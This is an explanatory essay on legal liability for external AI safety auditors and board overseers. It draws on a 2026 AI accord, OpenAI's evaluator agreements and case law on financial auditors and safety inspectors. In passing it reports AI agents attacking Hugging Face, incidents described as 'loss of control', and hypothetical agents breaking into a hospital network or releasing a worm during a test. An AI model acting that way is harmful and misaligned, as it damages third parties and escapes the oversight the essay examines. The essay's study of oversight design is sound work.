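# Liability of external AI safety auditors and board-level AI overseers

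## Who oversees AI companies from outside management, and how liability reaches them

Two kinds of people outside an AI company's management check its safety work. An external AI safety auditor is a person or firm from outside the company that assesses its models, safety controls or compliance with rules. Auditors who test models are usually called "evaluators". A board-level AI overseer is an independent director, a board member who does not work for the company, whose task is to supervise AI safety. If a model does harm that an auditor or overseer might have caught, the people who bore the loss may seek compensation from that auditor or overseer. Liability is the legal obligation to pay, and court decisions, statutes and contracts create or limit it.

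Both roles appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. The company runs the first two, which are internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and an internal team that checks those controls. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports and must make sure that problems get fixed.

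Under that wording, the auditor's task is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitor works as designed even if the design does not cover the relevant danger.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review pointed out that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no certification process. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, whether anyone must publish the results, or what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that the document mentions possibly turning its steps into law later.

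According to CNA (2026), the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord. An auditor who started on 31 December would have at most a month before that meeting if the committee met on schedule.

The Accord creates no duty that a victim could sue on, so a claim against an overseer needs another legal basis. That basis could be the contract between auditor and company, negligence law, securities law, company law, or a statute such as the new California laws on validating AI auditors that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions.

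### The auditor and the director

OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators show in some detail the conditions an external AI safety auditor works under. On 16 November 2026, the company announced agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI as saying that these efforts support its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI chose all four organisations. In many cases it also approves individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article is critical of OpenAI, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company.

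METR, a non-profit auditor, says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for assessing risks but accepts free use of companies' models. In the summer of 2026, two of its staff and a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. They estimated that they had used about $400,000 worth of free credits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

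Commercial firms charge clients, and some also help build the controls that the firms later assess. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that such a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny. Her own company sells accredited AI assurance, so she gains if buyers insist on formal qualifications, but her concern applies at least to OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which will help debug training runs. ITPro reported that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

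Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms give them less. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo's team may interview, and it can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, Mother Jones reported. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in the same report that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors may ask to talk to other employees.

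The time outsiders get varies even more than their access. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

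Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody has to publish anything. Evaluators have negotiated for broader publication rights. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to terms reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. Apollo's team may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. METR had weaker rights when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It added that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

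Lawyers call an outside professional a gatekeeper if they can prevent wrongdoing by withholding approval that a company needs. The Accord does not make a model's release depend on an auditor's approval, so an AI auditor influences a company mainly through what it tells the board and, where its contract allows, the public.

Directors differ from outside evaluators on nearly all of these points. Shareholders elect them, usually from a list that the sitting board draws up, and the company pays them, often partly in shares, so a director may profit from a fast launch. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a statute lets directors inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to their role, whereas an evaluator has only the access its contract grants. Directors lack time and, often, technical knowledge. Most have other occupations, they meet a limited number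 of times a year, and they depend heavily on papers that management prepares. But a board can order management to hold back a model, or replace the chief executive, and a committee has as much of that authority as the board delegates to it. The people best placed to find a danger therefore usually lack the authority to order a response.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an AI company's agents break into a hospital's network and shut it down for a week. Six months earlier, an external auditor had reported that the company's monitoring was working as intended. The hospital sues both the company and the auditor for negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take. To win against either, it has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused it a loss.

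Duty means that the auditor owed the hospital, and not only its client, an obligation to be careful. Many claims by outsiders fail for lack of a duty, because the auditor made its promises to the company and never dealt with the victim. The purpose of the audit can affect whether a duty exists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to validate safety claims and increase transparency, which suggests an audience beyond the company. But METR told the public not to rely on its June evaluation as formal oversight, which weighs against a duty to outsiders.

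Breach means that the auditor fell below the standard of reasonable care, which is hard to judge in a young profession. A court would have to decide how much a reasonable auditor should have found in six days on site, with a list of approved interviewees and a scope that the company wrote. It would look for professional standards to measure the work against, but the Accord contains none.

To prove causation, the hospital must show that a careful audit would have prevented the break-in. The auditor will answer that it had no power to stop the model and that the company might have ignored a bad report. Loss is the simplest element. The hospital must have suffered damage that money can compensate, so a near miss gives it no claim for damages.

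The hospital is an injured outsider, but the auditor's client, the AI company, could also sue the auditor for breach of contract or negligence. It would have little trouble showing that the auditor owed it a duty, because the contract creates one. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, where any damages go to the company. They typically allege a breach of fiduciary duty, the director's legal duty of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, this includes an oversight duty to try in good faith to monitor the company's risks. Shareholders who traded on false statements can also sue on their own behalf for securities fraud.

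Regulators and state attorneys general sue under statutes, and often don't have to show that any particular person lost money. California sued OpenAI itself in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. An overseer is an attractive defendant mainly when the company cannot pay or the overseer has insurance.

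The standard of liability, meaning how bad the overseer's conduct must have been, depends on the claim. The same facts can lead to different outcomes under different standards. Suppose the auditor in the hospital case read 200 of 5,000 flagged transcripts of the agents' activity and missed a pattern that foreshadowed the break-in.

| Standard | What the claimant must show about the conduct | The auditor who read 200 of 5,000 |
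|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing beyond the failure itself | Liable, however careful the sampling |
| Negligence | Less care than a reasonable auditor would take | Liable if reasonable auditors would have read more |
| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from ordinary care | Probably not liable, though an auditor who read none might be |
| Severe recklessness | Disregard of a danger so obvious that the auditor must have been aware of it | Liable if the 200 already made it obvious that the report would mislead |
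| Bad faith | Conscious disregard of a known duty | Liable if it knew that it had to read more and chose not to |
| Intent | A purpose to deceive or harm | Liable only if it wrote the report to mislead |

The categories overlap at the edges, and courts do not all define them the same way. Securities fraud, for instance, requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most US courts, severe recklessness. A claimant alleging negligence or gross negligence can win by proving what the overseer should have noticed, but a claim in the more serious categories depends largely on what the overseer actually knew.

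### Who pays in the end

An overseer whom a court finds at fault may still pay nothing. For directors, the first protection is exculpation, a provision in the company's charter that frees them from paying damages for careless but loyal conduct. If shareholders prove that the committee's carelessness cost the company $100 million, a director with this protection owes none of it. Exculpation does not cover bad faith, and it does not protect outside auditors.

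Indemnification is a company's promise to cover an overseer's legal costs or damages, so it depends on the company's ability to pay. In a derivative suit, the company would be reimbursing a director for damages the director owes to the company. Delaware law therefore lets the company cover a director's expenses in such a suit but not the judgment. Insurance can cover what indemnification does not. Companies buy policies for their directors, and auditors buy professional liability policies. The insurer pays up to a limit and normally excludes deliberate fraud.

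A liability cap is a limit, set by statute or contract, on what a claimant can recover from an overseer. A cap set by contract binds only those who agreed to it. For example, the auditor might carry $20 million of insurance and have a contract that caps its liability to the AI company at $1 million. If the AI company proves a loss of $100 million from a careless audit, it collects $1 million, which the insurer pays. If the hospital, which never signed the contract, proves the same loss, the cap does not apply. The insurer pays $20 million and the auditor owes the other $80 million, which would bankrupt most small firms.

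Any argument about incentives has to start from the amount the overseer pays personally. A harsher legal standard could change little for a director whose insurance covers the whole claim. But the prospect of years of litigation and a damaged reputation can frighten even people who are fully insured.

### What lower liability might change

Supporters of liability think an overseer with less to lose takes less care. Searching thoroughly for problems costs money and annoys the client, while most of the benefit goes to strangers such as the hospital. The client also decides what the auditor sees and whether to invite it back. The threat of damages gives the auditor a reason to search thoroughly anyway.

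Outside investigators do feel pressure from the client's side. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their investigation might discourage AI developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They said this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. They worked without a fee, and a firm that depends on renewing its contract presumably feels more pressure.

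Opponents of heavy liability first point out that good overseers can refuse the work. METR earns nothing from a risk assessment, so it would have no fee to offset the risk of a $100 million claim. It might be replaced by a firm with few assets and little reputation, the kind that the threat of damages influences least.

They also argue that liability can penalize auditors for investigating. If an auditor interviews an engineer and hears that someone switched off a monitor, its notes now contain a red flag (a warning sign that should lead it to investigate), and a claimant's lawyer will one day read them. An auditor who asked nothing would have no such record. Apollo's terms at OpenAI illustrate the difficulty, since its team may learn something from an employee that it is not free to publish.

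The strength of this argument depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, an auditor who doesn't ask questions can still be liable, because the claimant can argue that a reasonable auditor would have asked. Where the claimant must prove knowledge or bad faith, ignorance is a much better defence, and the safest course may be to review only what the company hands over. Lowering liability by moving from negligence to bad faith could therefore do more to discourage overseers from asking questions than capping damages and keeping the negligence standard would. Even a bad-faith standard, though, mainly threatens the overseer who finds a problem and fails to act on it.

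Part of the dispute persists because the two sides are often talking about different outcomes. They may mean who takes the job, how hard those people work once they have it, or whether they report what they find and, in a director's case, act on it. A change in liability can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another. If half of the competent evaluators left the field and the rest spent twice as long on each audit, a researcher who counted hours per audit would record an improvement even though far fewer companies had a competent auditor.

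A careful auditor can also fail to report what it finds. It might read all 5,000 transcripts and then agree to leave the worst finding out of its report. By contrast, a separate review by METR (2026), published in May, found that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the evidence that Anthropic had drawn from a survey about model use. METR does such reviews unpaid. Evidently something other than fear of damages, probably reputation and a sense of mission, can lead an evaluator to report bad news. But METR is only one non-profit, and it chose this work, so it is a poor guide to how a firm would behave if an AI company hired it in December to meet a deadline.

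## What courts require of financial auditors

Courts have heard claims against financial auditors for more than a century, and their decisions are the closest precedent for claims against AI safety auditors. A financial auditor examines the accounts a company's managers prepared and gives an opinion on whether those accounts present the company's finances fairly. The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies most of the evidence. Investors and lenders who have no contract with the auditor rely on the opinion, and some sue if the company collapses.

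### Who can sue a careless auditor

In February 1924, the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. Touche knew that Stern borrowed heavily and would show the balance sheet to lenders, and it supplied 32 numbered copies. Nobody told it who the lenders would be. One of them, a finance company called Ultramares, lent money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

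New York's highest court threw out that verdict in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Cardozo (1931) wrote that the jury was entitled to find the audit careless, but that Touche owed a duty of care only to its client. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single careless mistake could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted an earlier case in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to certify the weight for a particular buyer. That buyer could sue the weighers because informing him was the whole purpose of the job, whereas Touche's certificate was mainly for Stern to use in any deals it might make.

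Lenders could still sue for fraud. Touche was liable to them if it did not genuinely believe its own opinion, and Cardozo allowed juries to treat gross carelessness as evidence that it lacked that belief. He sent the fraud claim back for a new trial.

In 1985, New York loosened its rule slightly. An outsider can now sue for negligence if the auditor knew that its report would serve a particular purpose, knew that the outsider would rely on it, and did something that linked the two of them, such as meeting to discuss the audit. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, California's Supreme Court questioned why this contact should matter if the auditor already knows whom the audit is meant to benefit (Lucas, 1992).

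Most American courts have preferred section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that judges often adopt. Under section 552, an auditor who carelessly supplies false information is liable to the limited group of people it means to guide, or knows its client means to guide. Those people can recover only for losses in the transaction the auditor knew about, or a similar one. Suppose a client says it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan. Whichever bank makes the loan can sue, even if the auditor never knew its name. If the client instead asks for a routine annual audit and mentions no purpose, the bank has no claim, even though auditors know that banks read audits. The rule draws this distinction because an auditor who knows that a large sum depends on its report can charge more, insure itself or refuse the work.

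Section 552 also covers people with a public duty to supply information. They owe care to the whole class that the duty is meant to protect. A statute that required AI auditors to publish findings for the benefit of a group such as hospitals that buy AI systems might therefore create many more possible claimants than a private contract would.

New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a broader rule in Rosenblum v. Adler (1983). The Rosenblum family had sold its business to Giant Stores in exchange for Giant's shares, relying on accounts that Touche Ross had audited. Giant's managers had falsified the accounts, and the shares became worthless. The court held that an auditor owes a duty of care to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The judges expected the threat of liability to make audits more thorough, and insurance to spread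 the cost. Lucas found it arbitrary to require that the accounts come from the company, since an investor who got the same accounts from a stockbroker would have no claim. A later court opinion, reproduced in Harvard's *Economic Harm*, called the test "generally disfavored". In 1995, New Jersey's legislature replaced it with a rule that is in some respects even stricter on claimants than New York's. The auditor must have known of the specific claimant and transaction, and must have shown the claimant that it understood the claimant would rely on its work.

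In Britain, the leading case is Caparo v Dickman (1990). Caparo already held shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, when it read audited accounts showing a profit of £1.3 million. It bought the rest of the company and then alleged that Fidelity had actually made a loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care as an investor. Such a duty required foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the parties, and imposing it had to be fair, just and reasonable. The Lords reasoned that company law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the directors, not to help anyone, including an existing shareholder, decide whether to buy shares.

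A court following Caparo's reasoning would ask what an AI safety audit is for. An audit under the White House Accord serves the board committee, which suggests that the auditor owes a duty only to the company. A customer might have a stronger claim under section 552 if the AI company told the auditor that the customer would sign a contract only after reading the report.

These cases concern people who lost money by relying on an audit they had read. The hospital in the earlier example never saw the auditor's report, so it could not use even New Jersey's old rule. It would have to argue that the auditor owed a duty to bystanders, and courts accept such a duty more readily when someone suffers physical injury.

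### The dispute in Bily

Bily contains the fullest judicial argument about whether wider liability would make auditors more careful. The case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which sold the first mass-market portable personal computer. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts for 1982 that showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. Investors put money into the company early in 1983, ahead of a planned share offering, and by September it was bankrupt. The investors' expert listed more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and calculated that Osborne had lost over $3 million in 1982. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and had recommended writing to Osborne's board about its weak controls, but his superiors did not send the letter.

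The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded about $4.3 million for professional negligence. California's Supreme Court reversed that award by five votes to two.

Lucas, for the majority, argued that broad liability would be out of proportion to an auditor's fault. The client writes the accounts and controls who receives the report. An auditor doesn't have time to become an expert in the client's business, so it depends on what the client provides. Yet after a bankruptcy it faces claims for everything that anyone lent or invested. Lucas also doubted that the audit had caused the investors' losses. They were insiders and venture capitalists eager to invest in one of the fastest-growing companies in American history, and he did not believe that a $3 million loss in the accounts would have stopped them.

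Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting in the same case, replied that such liability was uncertain in amount but had limits. Accounts go out of date within a few years, and claimants must prove that they relied on the audit and that their reliance was reasonable. If juries can judge whether a witness is lying in other trials, they can do it here. She turned the point about dependence around, too: an auditor who depends on its client needs a counterweight, and liability to outsiders provides one. The client is a poor enforcer because inflated accounts seldom hurt it. (An AI company may have more reason to sue over a missed danger, since an accident could cost it a great deal, though its managers might not want their own conduct examined in court.)

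The majority also argued that investors and lenders can protect themselves by paying for their own investigation, asking for security or insisting that the auditor address its report to them. But as Kennard's opinion notes, one reliable audit spares every lender from repeating the same work. The majority's argument is weaker still for AI, because a stranger harmed by a model has had no chance to negotiate with anyone.

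On deterrence, Lucas relied on the legal scholar Daniel Fischel, who argued that an auditor's incentive to take care depends on how much being careful lowers the chance of being held liable. If careless auditors lose a $10 million claim 40% of the time, and careful auditors lose it 30% of the time because juries blame whoever is still solvent, care saves an auditor only $1 million in expected damages. If careful auditors lose 5% of the time, it saves $3.5 million. Raising damages increases the reward for care, but where courts make many mistakes, it also punishes careful auditors heavily, and they may avoid risky clients. Lucas thought young industries would find auditors scarcer and more expensive.

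Neither side had data. Kennard noted that New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi had used the foreseeability rule for years, and she argued that their legislatures would have abolished it if it had done serious harm. New Jersey's legislature did abolish it three years later, which weakens her argument, although a legislature may act because a profession lobbies well. As a compromise, she proposed keeping the duty but capping damages at a percentage of the audited company's reported net worth.

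Since *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), only the client can sue an auditor in California for general negligence in an audit. Outsiders whom the auditor knowingly intended to influence can sue for negligent misrepresentation, and a wider group can sue for fraud. Negligent misrepresentation requires a false statement in the report on which the outsider relied, so an auditor can reduce its exposure by claiming less. An AI auditor who searched carelessly but wrote a narrow, accurate report about one monitor would be less exposed to this claim than one who searched diligently but wrongly declared a model safe without good grounds.

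### How much care is enough

An auditor is not negligent merely because the accounts were wrong. Auditors of US public companies follow standards set by a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standards require auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no error large enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because auditors test samples, many figures are estimates, and managers may forge documents or lie. Auditors must also exercise professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and weighing the evidence critically instead of assuming that managers are honest.

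In a negligence trial, expert witnesses compare the auditor's work with these standards. Following them is strong evidence of care, though a court may decide that the profession's usual practice was inadequate. The standards also leave much open to dispute. Lucas described ten broad principles and a commonly used guide of more than 1,000 pages, and thought that few audits would escape criticism in hindsight.

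Auditors may normally check a sample of invoices, but in Ultramares they had to look at the invoices behind an entry that had no support in the company's journal. While a junior accountant from the audit firm Touche was updating Stern's ledger, a Stern employee added $706,843 of invented sales in his own handwriting. The junior saw the entry and included it in the total, assuming that someone would verify it later. A jury could find that nobody did. Touche said it had checked about 200 invoices, but it did not claim that these included any of the 17 behind the false entry. Those 17 lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers, and Cardozo wrote that a mere glance revealed how they differed from ordinary invoices. He accepted that a sample was probably enough for sales that staff had recorded in the usual way.

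Touche had other reasons to be suspicious. It found errors of $303,863 in an inventory that Stern had valued at $347,219, but only corrected the figure. It learned that Stern had pledged the same accounts to as many as four banks at once, and accepted an explanation from the employee who had made the false entry. An auditor may trust people who seem honest until something makes it suspicious, and then it must investigate. The AI auditor who read 200 of 5,000 flagged transcripts would have trouble defending that sample under this rule, because all 5,000 had already been marked as worth checking.

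An auditor is not negligent for missing a forgery that would have fooled a careful auditor. But if there were signs that a careful auditor would have followed up, the client's deception is no defence against a claim by someone to whom the auditor owed a duty. Cardozo observed that how suspicious an auditor must be may depend on who is owed the duty. An explanation that seems plausible when an auditor works only for its client may look inadequate when the auditor must also protect outsiders from that client.

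New York's highest court held in Kirschner v. KPMG (2010) that a company generally cannot recover from outside professionals for a fraud its managers committed on its behalf, even if the professionals were careless, because the law treats the managers' wrongdoing as the company's own. New Jersey has allowed some claims of this kind against negligent auditors. Under New York's approach, an AI company whose executives hid incident logs from a safety auditor to win customers would probably lose if it later sued the auditor for failing to find them.

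### Securities law and the BDO case

Federal securities law lets investors sue auditors whom they could not sue for ordinary negligence. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, someone who bought or sold securities can sue over a material false statement that caused a loss, even if the auditor did not know the investor existed. The Supreme Court held in Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976) that negligence is not enough for such a claim and that the investor must prove scienter. In that case, the president of a small brokerage had stolen customers' money and forbidden anyone else to open his mail. The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered the rule about the mail and then the fraud.

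The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder to start. Before they can demand internal documents, investors must now state particular facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. That inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

A recent case tested whether the standard wording of an audit report can support such a claim. In April 2017, the insurer AmTrust corrected five years of accounts. Its auditor, BDO, had stated that its audit for 2013 followed PCAOB standards. Investors alleged that BDO's partners signed working papers without reading them and issued the opinion before the audit was complete. According to a newspaper report that the investors cited, staff loaded unfinished documents into BDO's software to get the right time stamp and returned later to do some of the work. Bloomberg Tax's *Value of Public Company Audits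 at Stake in BDO High Court Appeal* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended three BDO auditors.

In August 2023, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for BDO, calling the statements in its audit opinion "so general" that a reasonable investor would not rely on them, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. In October 2024, the court replaced that ruling and reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned in *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024) that BDO could not have given a clean opinion without certifying that it had followed auditing standards, and that the absence of that certification would have warned investors. The investors did not have to connect BDO's false statement to any particular error in AmTrust's accounts.

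The court also found the allegations of recklessness sufficient. King & Spalding explained that the investors had accused BDO of knowingly concealing that its audit broke the rules, which is worse than failing to notice AmTrust's mistakes. By contrast, the Second Circuit dismissed the section 10(b) claim against AmTrust and its officers, because negligence or a change in accounting principles explained their errors better than fraud did.

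The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *BDO USA LLP v. New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds* (2025), which supported BDO, reasonably objected that nothing of substance had changed, because BDO's staff finished the work later and decided that the opinion could stand. It added that another federal appeals court requires a link between the false certification and errors in the accounts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, which left the ruling in place, according to Bradley's *Accounting Firms Face Increased Exposure to Securities Fraud Claims* (2025). Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* noted that the appeals court had not held that every false certification is material, but expected auditors to find it harder to get cases dismissed early. The ruling let the case proceed on the investors' allegations without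 finding BDO liable.

The safest lesson for an AI auditor is to describe its methods truthfully. If it says it tested a model according to a named protocol but knows it skipped the tests, the audited company's investors could have a basis for a fraud claim, even if nobody can show that the tests would have found anything. The investors would still have to persuade a court that the statement mattered to them, and there is no AI equivalent yet of the PCAOB standards the Second Circuit relied on.

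Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher, but it applies only to the registration statement that a company files before offering securities to the public. If the part that an auditor certified contains a material error, buyers can sue without proving negligence or scienter. The auditor can avoid liability by proving that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. Outside directors have a similar defence. Buyers' total recovery cannot exceed the amount of the offering. The section 11 claim against BDO failed because the investors' lawyers had argued it only in a footnote to their opening brief.

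Section 11 also covers engineers and other people whose profession "gives authority" to their statements, if they consented to being named. An AI safety auditor who let a company cite its report in a registration statement might be covered, but only if a court accepted that AI safety auditing is such a profession.

### Shares, caps and agreements

Before 1995, an auditor that was partly to blame for a securities fraud could have to pay the whole loss if its client was bankrupt. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 introduced proportionate liability for defendants who did not knowingly break the law. If investors lose $100 million and a jury holds a reckless auditor 20% responsible and its bankrupt client 80%, the auditor pays $20 million, plus up to half that amount again because the client cannot pay, for a total of up to $30 million. It may owe somewhat more to investors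 of modest means who lost a large part of their wealth. An auditor that knew of the fraud can still owe the full $100 million.

That $70 million difference gives an auditor a reason to avoid learning too much. Researchers have had to measure separately whether audits got worse. The Act does not give auditors the same relief under section 11, where a careless auditor can still be liable for the whole loss.

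Another part of the Act discourages deliberate ignorance by requiring auditors of public companies to use procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would materially affect the accounts. If an auditor finds a serious one and senior managers do not deal with it, the auditor must tell the board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must report to the SEC itself, and it cannot be sued privately over the contents of that report. The Accord has no comparable step for an AI auditor whose warnings the board ignores.

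Germany directly caps the damages an auditor can owe. Section 323 of its Commercial Code makes auditors liable to the company they audit and its affiliates, and forbids them to reduce that liability by contract. Until 2021, an auditor of a listed company owed at most €4 million for an audit unless it had acted intentionally. In June 2020, the payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The cap was about 0.2% of that sum. Parliament responded by raising the limits and treating gross negligence separately.

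| Audited company | Cap before the 2021 reform | Cap for negligence now | Cap for gross negligence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

How much an auditor of a listed company can owe now depends heavily on the definition of gross negligence. An auditor found negligent owes at most €16 million, but one found grossly negligent could owe the whole loss.

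In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company and its auditor agree to limit the auditor's liability. Each agreement must cover a single financial year, be approved by the shareholders and appear in the company's published disclosures. The limit can be a sum of money or a formula, such as the auditor's fair share of the blame. If a court finds the limit lower than is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, the limit rises to that amount. Since Caparo leaves the company as the main claimant, such an agreement can limit most of a British auditor's liability for negligence.

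American regulators are more suspicious of such promises. The SEC does not consider an auditor independent if the client has agreed to indemnify the auditor for its own negligence.

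## What courts require of safety certifiers and inspectors

Unlike a careless financial audit, which costs investors money, a careless check of a hoist, dam or medical implant can kill people. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes bodily harm and property damage as the standard injuries in negligence law, whereas courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. Patients also have no way to inspect the factories that make their implants, while investors can at least try to protect themselves by contract.

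Physical harm usually has natural limits, too. A falling hoist injures only the people on it or under it, but harm from AI may not be so contained. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages property on millions of machines. The article adds that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large-scale harm, so a court that worried about an indeterminate class of lenders might also worry about the worm's victims.

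### The three routes in section 324A

The main American rule on careless inspections is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the same summary of American law that contains the rule on auditors' statements. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people or their property. If they do it carelessly and a third person suffers physical harm, that person can sue if at least one of these conditions holds:

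- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The inspector had undertaken to perform a duty that the client owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the inspector.

Suppose an inspector misses a crack in a factory's boiler, and the boiler later explodes and injures a worker. The first route probably fails. A newer version of the rule, which the blog post *Torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014) reproduces, compares the risk with what it would have been if nobody had undertaken the work, and the crack would have been there without the inspection. But an inspector who loosened a valve and forgot to tighten it would have made the boiler more dangerous.

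The second route looks better for the worker, because the factory owes its workers a reasonably safe workplace and has handed part of that job to the inspector. Under the third route, the worker could show that the factory skipped its own boiler check because the inspector had just done one. She wouldn't need to have heard of the inspector. That gives her a large advantage over the investors in the last section, who generally had to prove that they themselves had relied on the audit. In *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), a case against an insurer, Georgia's Supreme Court adopted section 324A and called it the majority rule.

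Courts disagree about how much of the client's duty an inspector must take over. Some require the inspector to replace the client's own safety checks, so an inspector who adds another check owes the workers no duty under the second route. Others require only that the inspector take over some part of the client's duty.

In 2018, a California appeals court chose the more generous reading, holding that a paid safety consultant can be liable without taking over a client's whole duty to its workers. A dairy had hired the consultant for $24,000 a year under an oral agreement. In August 2012, the consultant inspected the site and ran a training session that covered tractor safety. Four weeks later, a driver who had attended the session ran over and killed a worker. The consultant argued that it had only assisted the dairy and had never taken full responsibility for its workers, but the court said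 that full responsibility wasn't required. In a similar Arkansas case from 1997, it didn't matter that the inspection company had no authority to carry out its own recommendations.

The California court sent the case back because, without a written contract, nobody could tell what the consultant had promised to do. It did not find the consultant negligent. An AI auditor that accepts an informal assignment could likewise have to pay lawyers to argue about the scope of its work before anyone considers its quality.

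An inspector may also find a danger and tell only its client. In *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (Pennsylvania Superior Court, 2011), an engineering firm had tested emissions from a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982 and found that they exceeded federal limits. It told the plant's owners but not the government or the neighbours. A neighbour sued the firm under section 324A, alleging that the emissions had caused a chronic lung disease, and the trial court ruled for the firm before trial. An AI evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement could be in a similar position.

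### Insurers that inspected workplaces

In Nelson v. Union Wire Rope (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, held an insurer liable for careless safety inspections. A construction hoist carrying workers in Florida had fallen several floors, killing some and injuring others. The employer's workers' compensation insurer had been inspecting the site, though it had no legal duty to do so. The court held that once the insurer chose to inspect, it had to take reasonable care, and that the workers could sue if it did not.

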